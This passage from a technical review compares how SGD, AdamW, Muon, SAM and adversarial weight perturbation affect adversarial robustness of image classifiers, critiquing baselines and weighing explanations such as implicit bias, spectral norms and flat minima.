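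Some of these rankings depend on the checkpoint. At the end of training, Muon led SGD on all three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 because SGD had lost more robustness late in training. On ViT-B, Muon lost 10.4 points after its peak, compared with 4.8 for SGD, so Muon does not prevent robust overfitting.

Muon added little to the training time. On WideResNet-34-20, training took 51 hours 47 minutes with SGD, 51 hours 52 minutes with AdamW and 52 hours 29 minutes with Muon. Most of the computation goes into the attacks, which take the same time whichever optimiser updates the weights.

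Muon also learned faster at first. On PreActResNet-18, it reached 40–44% robust accuracy within 10 to 15 epochs, while SGD was still at 25–35%. Yan and colleagues conclude that Muon can match SGD in about a third of the training time. But SGD's learning rate stayed at its initial value until about epoch 33, and lowering it earlier might have let SGD catch up sooner.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

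Yan and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose neighbours have a low loss too. SAM first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L( θ + ρ · g/‖g‖ )

The constant ρ, here 0.05, is the length of the uphill step.

On WideResNet-34-10, SAM reached 46.1% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint and 46.2% at the end of training. Muon's best result was 0.6 points higher than SAM's, but its final result was 2.4 points lower. SAM also kept its robustness through the end of training on ViT-B, going from 28.1% to 28.5%, but its best result was below SGD's and Muon's. SAM's clean accuracy on ViT-B was only 51.7%.

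SAM needs two gradients for each weight update instead of one. Training with a ten-step attack already takes about eleven passes through the network per update, and SAM adds only one more. In one comparison on WideResNet-34-10, training took 18.8 hours with SAM, 12% longer than the 16.8 hours with Muon.

### A weak baseline for SGD

Muon's lead on the wide networks depends on unusually poor results for SGD. Yan and colleagues found that larger networks trained with SGD were less robust, whereas Pang and colleagues found the opposite.

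| Network | SGD, Pang and colleagues | SGD, Yan and colleagues | Muon, Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 or PreActResNet-18 | 48.5 | 45.8 | 43.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 52.2 | 44.1 | 46.7 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 46.6 |

Muon beats Yan and colleagues' SGD baseline by 2.6 points on WideResNet-34-10, but it trails Pang and colleagues' SGD baseline by 5.5 points on that network and by 6.7 points on WideResNet-34-20. Kanai and colleagues also reported higher SGD results than Yan and colleagues, by about two points on PreActResNet-18 and eight on WideResNet-34-10.

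A stronger attack in the newer study can't explain the gap, because the older figures come from AutoAttack. Yan and colleagues say their main test is a version of PGD with adaptive step sizes, which is one of the attacks in AutoAttack. They also report AutoAttack results for WideResNet-34-10, but these match the main results to two decimal places for all three optimisers. AutoAttack normally lowers accuracy at least slightly, so the same measurements probably appear under two names. The ranking on this network still holds under other attacks. With 100-step PGD, accuracy was 46.5% for SGD, 44.6% for AdamW and 49.4% for Muon.

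The learning rate is a more likely cause. Yan and colleagues report an initial learning rate of 1.0 for convolutional networks, ten times the value Pang and colleagues used with SGD. At the same weight decay of 0.0005, this higher rate also makes SGD shrink the weights ten times as much per update. On WideResNet-34-20, SGD even did worse than AdamW, which is hard to reconcile with the older study, where AdamW trailed SGD by about six points.

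Yan and colleagues don't give separate learning rates for the three optimisers on these networks. A learning rate of 1.0 for AdamW would be 10,000 times the one Pang and colleagues used. Muon may also be poorly tuned, so its results could improve. The experiment suggests that Muon works better than SGD with these settings on wide networks, but it doesn't show that Muon would beat a well-tuned SGD.

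Checkpoint selection caused a further problem in some of the other tests. Yan and colleagues selected every "best" checkpoint by its accuracy under per-pixel attacks, even when the network had trained on a different kind of attack. When WideResNet-34-10 was trained with SGD on attacks that limit the sum of all changes, the selected checkpoint had 33.3% accuracy under such attacks, while the final network had 51.0%. Muon's lead under these attacks was 20 points at the selected checkpoints but only seven at the end of training.

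On ImageNet, the optimisers used different learning rates, 1.0 for SGD and 0.0001 for AdamW and Muon. SGD beat Muon by 3.2 points on a test of about 2,000 images. Yan and colleagues attribute this to limited tuning of Muon and do not treat the result as final. The same caution should apply to Muon's lead on the wide CIFAR-10 networks.

### AdamW can train robust transformers

AdamW's 12.1% on ViT-B is close to the 10% expected from guessing, but AdamW does not always perform this poorly. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 46% under AutoAttack for the same type of network trained with AdamW.

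The networks had already learned to classify ImageNet pictures before being trained adversarially for 40 epochs with perturbations of up to 8/255. The experiments compared two learning-rate schedules, a cyclic one that raises the rate and then lowers it, and a piecewise one that cuts it at fixed epochs. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and Swin-B is another transformer. All figures are AutoAttack accuracies.

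| Optimiser and schedule | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B, Imagenette | Swin-B, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, cyclic | 46.2 | 45.2 | 66.8 | 72.4 |
| AdamW, piecewise | 46.8 | 10.0 | 59.4 | 10.0 |
| SGD, cyclic | 48.9 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 74.4 |
| SGD, piecewise | 49.1 | 46.9 | 67.0 | 74.6 |

SGD led AdamW by only 0.2 to 2.3 points when each optimiser used its better schedule. AdamW was much more sensitive to the schedule, and Swin-B failed to learn with AdamW and piecewise cuts. Pang and colleagues tested AdamW only with piecewise cuts, which may have put it at a disadvantage in their comparison.

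This comparison also gave AdamW a large weight decay of 0.3, with a learning rate of 0.0005, so weight decay shrank the weights by 0.015% per update. The figure for SGD was similar, at 0.01%, if its momentum was the usual 0.9. The smaller gap in robust accuracy fits the idea that AdamW did worse in the older study because its weight decay was too low, although the networks and the pre-training also differed.

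Pre-training and gradient clipping mattered far more than the optimiser. Pre-training on ordinary images raised robust accuracy by about 16 points on average. ViT-B reached 48.3% under AutoAttack with gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a set limit, but stayed at 10% accuracy without it. In Yan and colleagues' study, ViT-B trained with SGD reached 31.0%, which is 18 points below Mo and colleagues' best result, so training choices like these probably affected Yan and colleagues' transformer results more than the choice between SGD and Muon.

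### Adam for clean images, SGD for attacked ones

The best optimiser may also depend on whether the training images are clean or attacked. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalist++* with a method that trains one copy of a network on clean images, one on attacks limited per pixel and one on attacks limited in Euclidean length. The method keeps a running average of the three copies' weights and, later in training, regularly copies this average back to all three.

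One experiment started with SGD for every copy, then switched one copy at a time to Adam. Using Adam for the clean copy gave the combined network its highest clean accuracy and left robustness about the same. Using Adam for either attacked copy clearly reduced robustness to the corresponding attack.

The experiment separates the two kinds of training better than comparing whole networks can. But it again used only one initial learning rate for Adam, 0.0001, and the result may be due to that rate suiting clean images better than attacked ones.

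### Would margin-based losses keep their gains?

All five optimiser comparisons used standard adversarial training or a variant of it with several types of attack, so they do not show whether MART, MMA, MAIL or SOVR would keep its advantage or disadvantage with Adam or Muon. The closest evidence comes from Pang and colleagues, who tested TRADES at two weight decays. TRADES beat standard adversarial training at both, but its lead was smaller at the better weight decay.

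The optimiser and the loss function may interact. MAIL's weights, for example, depend on the scale of the logits, so if one optimiser produces larger logits than another, MAIL would need different settings for each.

A fair test would have to tune the learning rate and weight decay for every combination of loss and optimiser. Two losses, three optimisers and three values of each setting would already require 54 training runs. One Muon run on WideResNet-34-10 took 16.8 hours, so 54 runs of that length would take about 38 days on a single graphics card, not counting repeats to measure the variation between runs.

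## Why would the optimiser affect robustness?

Many sets of weights can fit the same training images, and some are far more sensitive than others to small changes in the input. The optimiser influences which set training reaches. Researchers have linked its effect on robustness to the size of the final weights, the flatness of the loss around them, and limits on each update.

### Weights on patterns that never occur

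*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compared gradient descent with sign descent, a simplified Adam without memory. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, η, and uses only the sign of the weight's gradient to choose the direction.

Their example is a linear model with three inputs, like three pixels in a row. Every image is a mixture of a constant pattern (1, 1, 1) and a slope (1, 0, −1). A third pattern, (1, −2, 1), never occurs in the data, so the model's weight on it has no effect on the training error. An attacker can still add that pattern to an image.

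With each pattern scaled to length 1, the correct weights on the first two are 5 and 10. The constant pattern has a variance of 0.01, and the slope pattern has a variance of 0.0025. The weights start close to zero, and the learning rate is η = 0.01.

The gradient is always a mixture of the first two patterns, so gradient descent leaves the weight on the third at its initial value of 0.02.

Sign descent starts with a gradient of about (−0.047, −0.029, −0.011) on the three pixel weights, so it raises all three by 0.01 per step. After 112 steps the gradient's last entry becomes positive, and the update changes to (0.01, 0.01, −0.01). Each step with this new update also changes the weight on the unused pattern by −0.008. About 528 of these steps bring that weight to −4.3, and later steps don't correct it.

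For a model that fits the data exactly, the squared-error loss under a Euclidean attack of length ε is ε²/2 times the squared length of the weights. With ε = √2, the loss is 5² + 10² + 0.02² = 125 for gradient descent and 5² + 10² + 4.3² = 143 for sign descent, which is 15% higher. Ma and colleagues measured almost the same ratio, 1.146, in their experiment.

Robustness to a per-pixel attack depends on the sum of the absolute pixel weights, not the length of the weight vector. The table compares three solutions that fit the data equally well, apart from tiny errors.

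| Solution | Pixel weights | Length | Sum of absolute values | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 9.97, 2.87, −4.18 | 11.2 | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Sign descent | 8.21, 6.39, −5.94 | 12.0 | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| Most robust per pixel | 11.40, 0, −2.74 | 11.7 | 14.1 | 11.4 |

Sign descent is the least robust of the three to both kinds of attack, although its largest weight is the smallest. Gradient descent isn't ideal against per-pixel attacks either.

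In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) extend this kind of analysis to adversarial training. Their proof covers linear classifiers trained on separable data with an exponential loss and infinitely small steps. In this setting, each optimiser in a broad family approaches the robust solution whose weights are smallest by that optimiser's own measure of size. Gradient descent favours weights with a small Euclidean length, while coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, favours weights with a small sum of absolute values.

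In their simulations, the optimisers did about equally well on new data without attacks, but gradient descent did worse than coordinate descent under per-pixel attacks. The best choice also depends on the data. If most inputs are zero but the true rule uses nearly all of them, then according to their theory, a small Euclidean length is better even against per-pixel attacks. They also found evidence in neural networks that the choice of optimiser matters more as the perturbation budget grows.

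### Sensitivity in trained networks

Photographs also contain patterns that a classifier barely needs. Ma and colleagues split training images into frequencies, from broad shading to fine checkerboards, and removed more than half of the frequencies, either the weakest or the highest. Training on the filtered images hardly changed accuracy on the original test images.

They then added noise of equal strength to one band of frequencies at a time. Noise in the lowest band affected networks trained with SGD, Adam and RMSprop about equally. As the frequency of the noise increased, its effect on the SGD networks quickly fell to almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, however, noise in some of the higher bands greatly reduced the accuracy of the Adam and RMSprop networks.

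To measure sensitivity to any change in the input, they computed an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the bounds for its layers. Robust accuracy here is the average accuracy under random noise and two kinds of attack. For CIFAR-100, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the network's top five predictions.

| Dataset | Lipschitz bound: SGD, Adam, RMSprop | Robust accuracy: SGD, Adam, RMSprop |
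|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.8, 5.8, 6.2 | 78.0, 65.6, 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.8, 28.7, 37.8 | 63.2, 57.7, 56.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.4, 41.9, 41.7 | 55.7, 45.3, 47.6 |

SGD had the smallest bound and the highest robust accuracy on all seven datasets tested. But the gap between two optimisers' bounds is a poor guide to the gap in their robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound was only 4% above SGD's, while its robust accuracy was ten points lower. The bound is also loose, because the inputs that one layer stretches most need not be the ones the next layer stretches most.

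These networks had no weight decay, and Ma and colleagues searched over learning rates, so poorly matched weight decay can't explain the differences. But they trained every network on unaltered images, and none was robust by the usual standard. On CIFAR-10, even SGD's accuracy fell below 1% at a budget of 4/255.

Applying the explanation to adversarial training is therefore an inference, and the linear example gives a reason to doubt it. Once training includes attacks, the loss contains the term ε²/2 times the squared length of the weights. The weight of −4.3 on the unused pattern then increases the loss, and the term's gradient pushes that weight back towards zero under either optimiser. This removes much of the freedom that allowed the two solutions to differ.

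### Muon's limit on each layer

Yan and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the size of each update. A layer's spectral norm is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input. Muon's update has singular values close to 1, so with learning rate η and weight decay λ the norm of the weights W obeys

‖W_new‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ) · ‖W_old‖ + η(1 + e)

where e is the small error in Muon's approximation. Weight decay removes a fixed fraction of the norm, and the update adds at most η(1 + e). The two balance at (1 + e)/λ, so a layer that starts below this value can never exceed it.

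With their weight decay of 0.0005, the ceiling is 2,000 if the approximation is exact, though Yan and colleagues put it at about 2,200. The largest norms they measured during adversarial training were between about 1 and 55, whichever optimiser they used.

This ceiling is too high to give a useful guarantee of robustness. Yan and colleagues' robustness theorem multiplies the ceilings of all the layers, so a guarantee on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would require a logit margin above 19 billion for a plain three-layer network and about 6 × 10⁵⁹ for 18 layers. In Kanai and colleagues' experiments, the average margin under standard adversarial training was 3.66. Yan and colleagues describe their theorem as a structural statement rather than a usable certificate.

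AdamW also limits how large the weights can grow, though less tightly than Muon. With the usual settings, it can't move a weight by more than about 7.3η in one step, apart from weight decay. The same balance between updates and weight decay then limits every weight to about 7.3/λ.

The measured spectral norms are evidence against a simple link between weight size and robustness. On PreActResNet-18, AdamW had the smallest norms of the three optimisers and the lowest robust accuracy. On WideResNet-34-10 and ViT-B, it had the largest norms.

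The ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its smallest fits the results on PreActResNet-18 better. It stayed near 5 with Muon and was similar with SGD, but rose to about 50 with AdamW within 30 epochs. Yan and colleagues suggest that balanced singular values matter more than small ones. This is a correlation in one network, and AdamW's learning rate or weight decay could have caused both the imbalance and the lower robustness.

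### Does Muon lower the loss faster?

A second theorem by Yan and colleagues gives a minimum amount by which one Muon step lowers the adversarial loss. They argue that this guarantee is larger than SGD's. Without momentum or approximation error, the guaranteed reductions are

- Muon: η · (sum of the gradient's singular values) − (c/2) · η² · (number of non-zero singular values)
- SGD: η · (sum of their squares) − (c/2) · η² · (sum of their squares)

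where c limits how fast the gradient can change. For the earlier example, with singular values of 4 and 2, Muon's guarantee is 6η − cη² and SGD's is 20η − 10cη². At the best learning rate for each, these come to 9/c and 10/c. Under this assumption, Muon's best guarantee can equal SGD's but never exceed it, whatever the singular values.

The theorem also requires the adversarial loss to be smooth in the weights, but Liu and colleagues showed, in their analysis of large budgets, that its gradient can jump. Muon did lower the training loss faster in the experiments, but that doesn't explain higher robustness on test images, because robust overfitting sets in while training loss is still falling.

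### How SAM and adversarial weight perturbation find flat minima

The flatness explanation deals directly with the gap between training and test images. SAM and AWP both look for flat minima, where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly. They do this by minimising the worst loss nearby:

min over θ of [ max over small v of L(θ + v) ]

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) explains that this objective is the ordinary loss, L(θ), plus a sharpness term, L(θ + v) − L(θ), where v is the worst-case change to the weights.

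For a single weight θ, the losses 50θ² and 0.5θ² both have a minimum of zero at θ = 0. If v can be up to 0.05, the worst nearby loss is 0.125 for the first and 0.00125 for the second, so the new objective favours the flatter one.

AWP comes from Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. For each batch, it does the following:

1. It attacks the images with PGD.
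2. It computes the gradient of the batch's adversarial loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights uphill by v.
3. It computes a new gradient at the shifted weights, using the same attacked images.
4. It applies this gradient as an ordinary SGD update and removes v.

The image attack searches for the worst change to each picture separately, while v is the worst change for the whole batch. The first two steps can alternate several times, but Wu, Xia and Wang found that one round was enough.

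SAM follows nearly the same procedure as AWP when the training images are adversarial. The main difference is how each method limits v, the change to the weights. SAM limits the norm of the whole change to ρ, whereas AWP limits the norm of each layer's change to a fixed fraction of the norm of that layer's weights.

It matters whether the limit on weight changes is absolute, as in SAM, or relative, as in AWP, because ReLU networks can represent the same function at different scales. Suppose two successive layers have one weight each, both equal to 2. Changing them to 20 and 0.2 leaves the output the same. A SAM step of 0.05 could change the second weight by at most 2.5% before the rescaling, but by up to 25% after it. AWP with a limit of 0.5% could change it by at most 0.5% in either case. Rescaling can also make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without affecting how well the network generalises,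 so raw sharpness is an unreliable measure of generalisation.

### Evidence for flatness

Wu, Xia and Wang trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. By the end, the network correctly classified 84% of the training images under a ten-step PGD attack, but only 43% of the test images. They measured flatness by moving the weights in random directions, scaled to the size of the network's filters, and generating new attacks at each point. Earlier studies had reused attacks made for the original weights, which underestimates the loss, and had found no clear link between flatness and robustness.

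The loss was flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then became sharper as the gap between training and test accuracy grew. TRADES, MART, early stopping and training with extra unlabelled data all produced flatter losses and smaller gaps than standard training.

A small gap does not guarantee high robustness. Early stopping gave the flattest loss but not the highest robust test accuracy, because the network withstood attacks on only about 60% of the training images. Flatness helps only if the network has also learned to resist attacks during training.

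A later method, from *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), softens the training labels and also produced a flatter loss than standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

AWP provides stronger evidence than a correlation between flatness and robustness because it is designed to change flatness. In the experiments on margin-maximising cross-entropy, adding AWP raised standard training's accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.6 points, although shifting the weights during training may also help in ways unrelated to flatness.

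Flatness explains the benefits of SAM and AWP better than it explains why SGD outperforms AdamW. If flatness were the reason, we would expect SGD to lose less robust accuracy after its peak than AdamW does. In Yan and colleagues' runs on PreActResNet-18, SGD lost more but still ended with higher robust accuracy.

### What the explanations predict for margin-based losses

What follows is reasoning from these explanations, not a report of experiments that combine each loss with each optimiser.

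A loss that concentrates on hard images bases its gradient on fewer examples. One can estimate the effective number as (Σω)² / Σω², where ω is an example's weight. For a batch of 128 with equal shares of images like A, B and C, MAIL's milder weights (0.02, 0.62 and 0.95) give an effective batch of 84. The more extreme weights that Wang, Liu and colleagues used with cross-entropy give 45. If the examples' gradients are independent and similar in size before weighting, an effective batch of 45 makes the variance of the batch gradient 2.8 times as high as with equal weights.

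If weight size is the main cause, the choice of optimiser should matter more for GAIRAT and MAIL than for TRADES or SOVR. In the linear example, the optimisers differed only in the weights that the data left free. GAIRAT and MAIL nearly ignore secure images, which leaves more weights free, and Adam could enlarge them. TRADES and SOVR keep a full cross-entropy term for secure images, so they should leave fewer weights free.

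Muon's fixed update size could help or hurt robustness. A few images with very large gradients can't cause an unusually large step, as they can with SGD. But Muon also enlarges weak directions, which may be noise. If a real pattern has a singular value of 4 in the gradient and noise has one of 0.1, Muon gives them equal strength in the update. Noisier gradients should therefore reduce Muon's advantage, and larger batches should restore some of it.

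If the flatness explanation is right, heavily weighted losses should overfit the few images they emphasise, end in sharper minima and gain more than standard training from SAM or AWP. The closest evidence is inconclusive. SOVR led standard training on wide networks by about one point both with and without AWP, but SOVR doesn't shrink the loss on easy images. Contrary to the prediction, MART's loss was flatter than that of standard training, but MART keeps its full cross-entropy term on every image. GAIRAT and MAIL would be a better test because they don't keep the full loss on every image.
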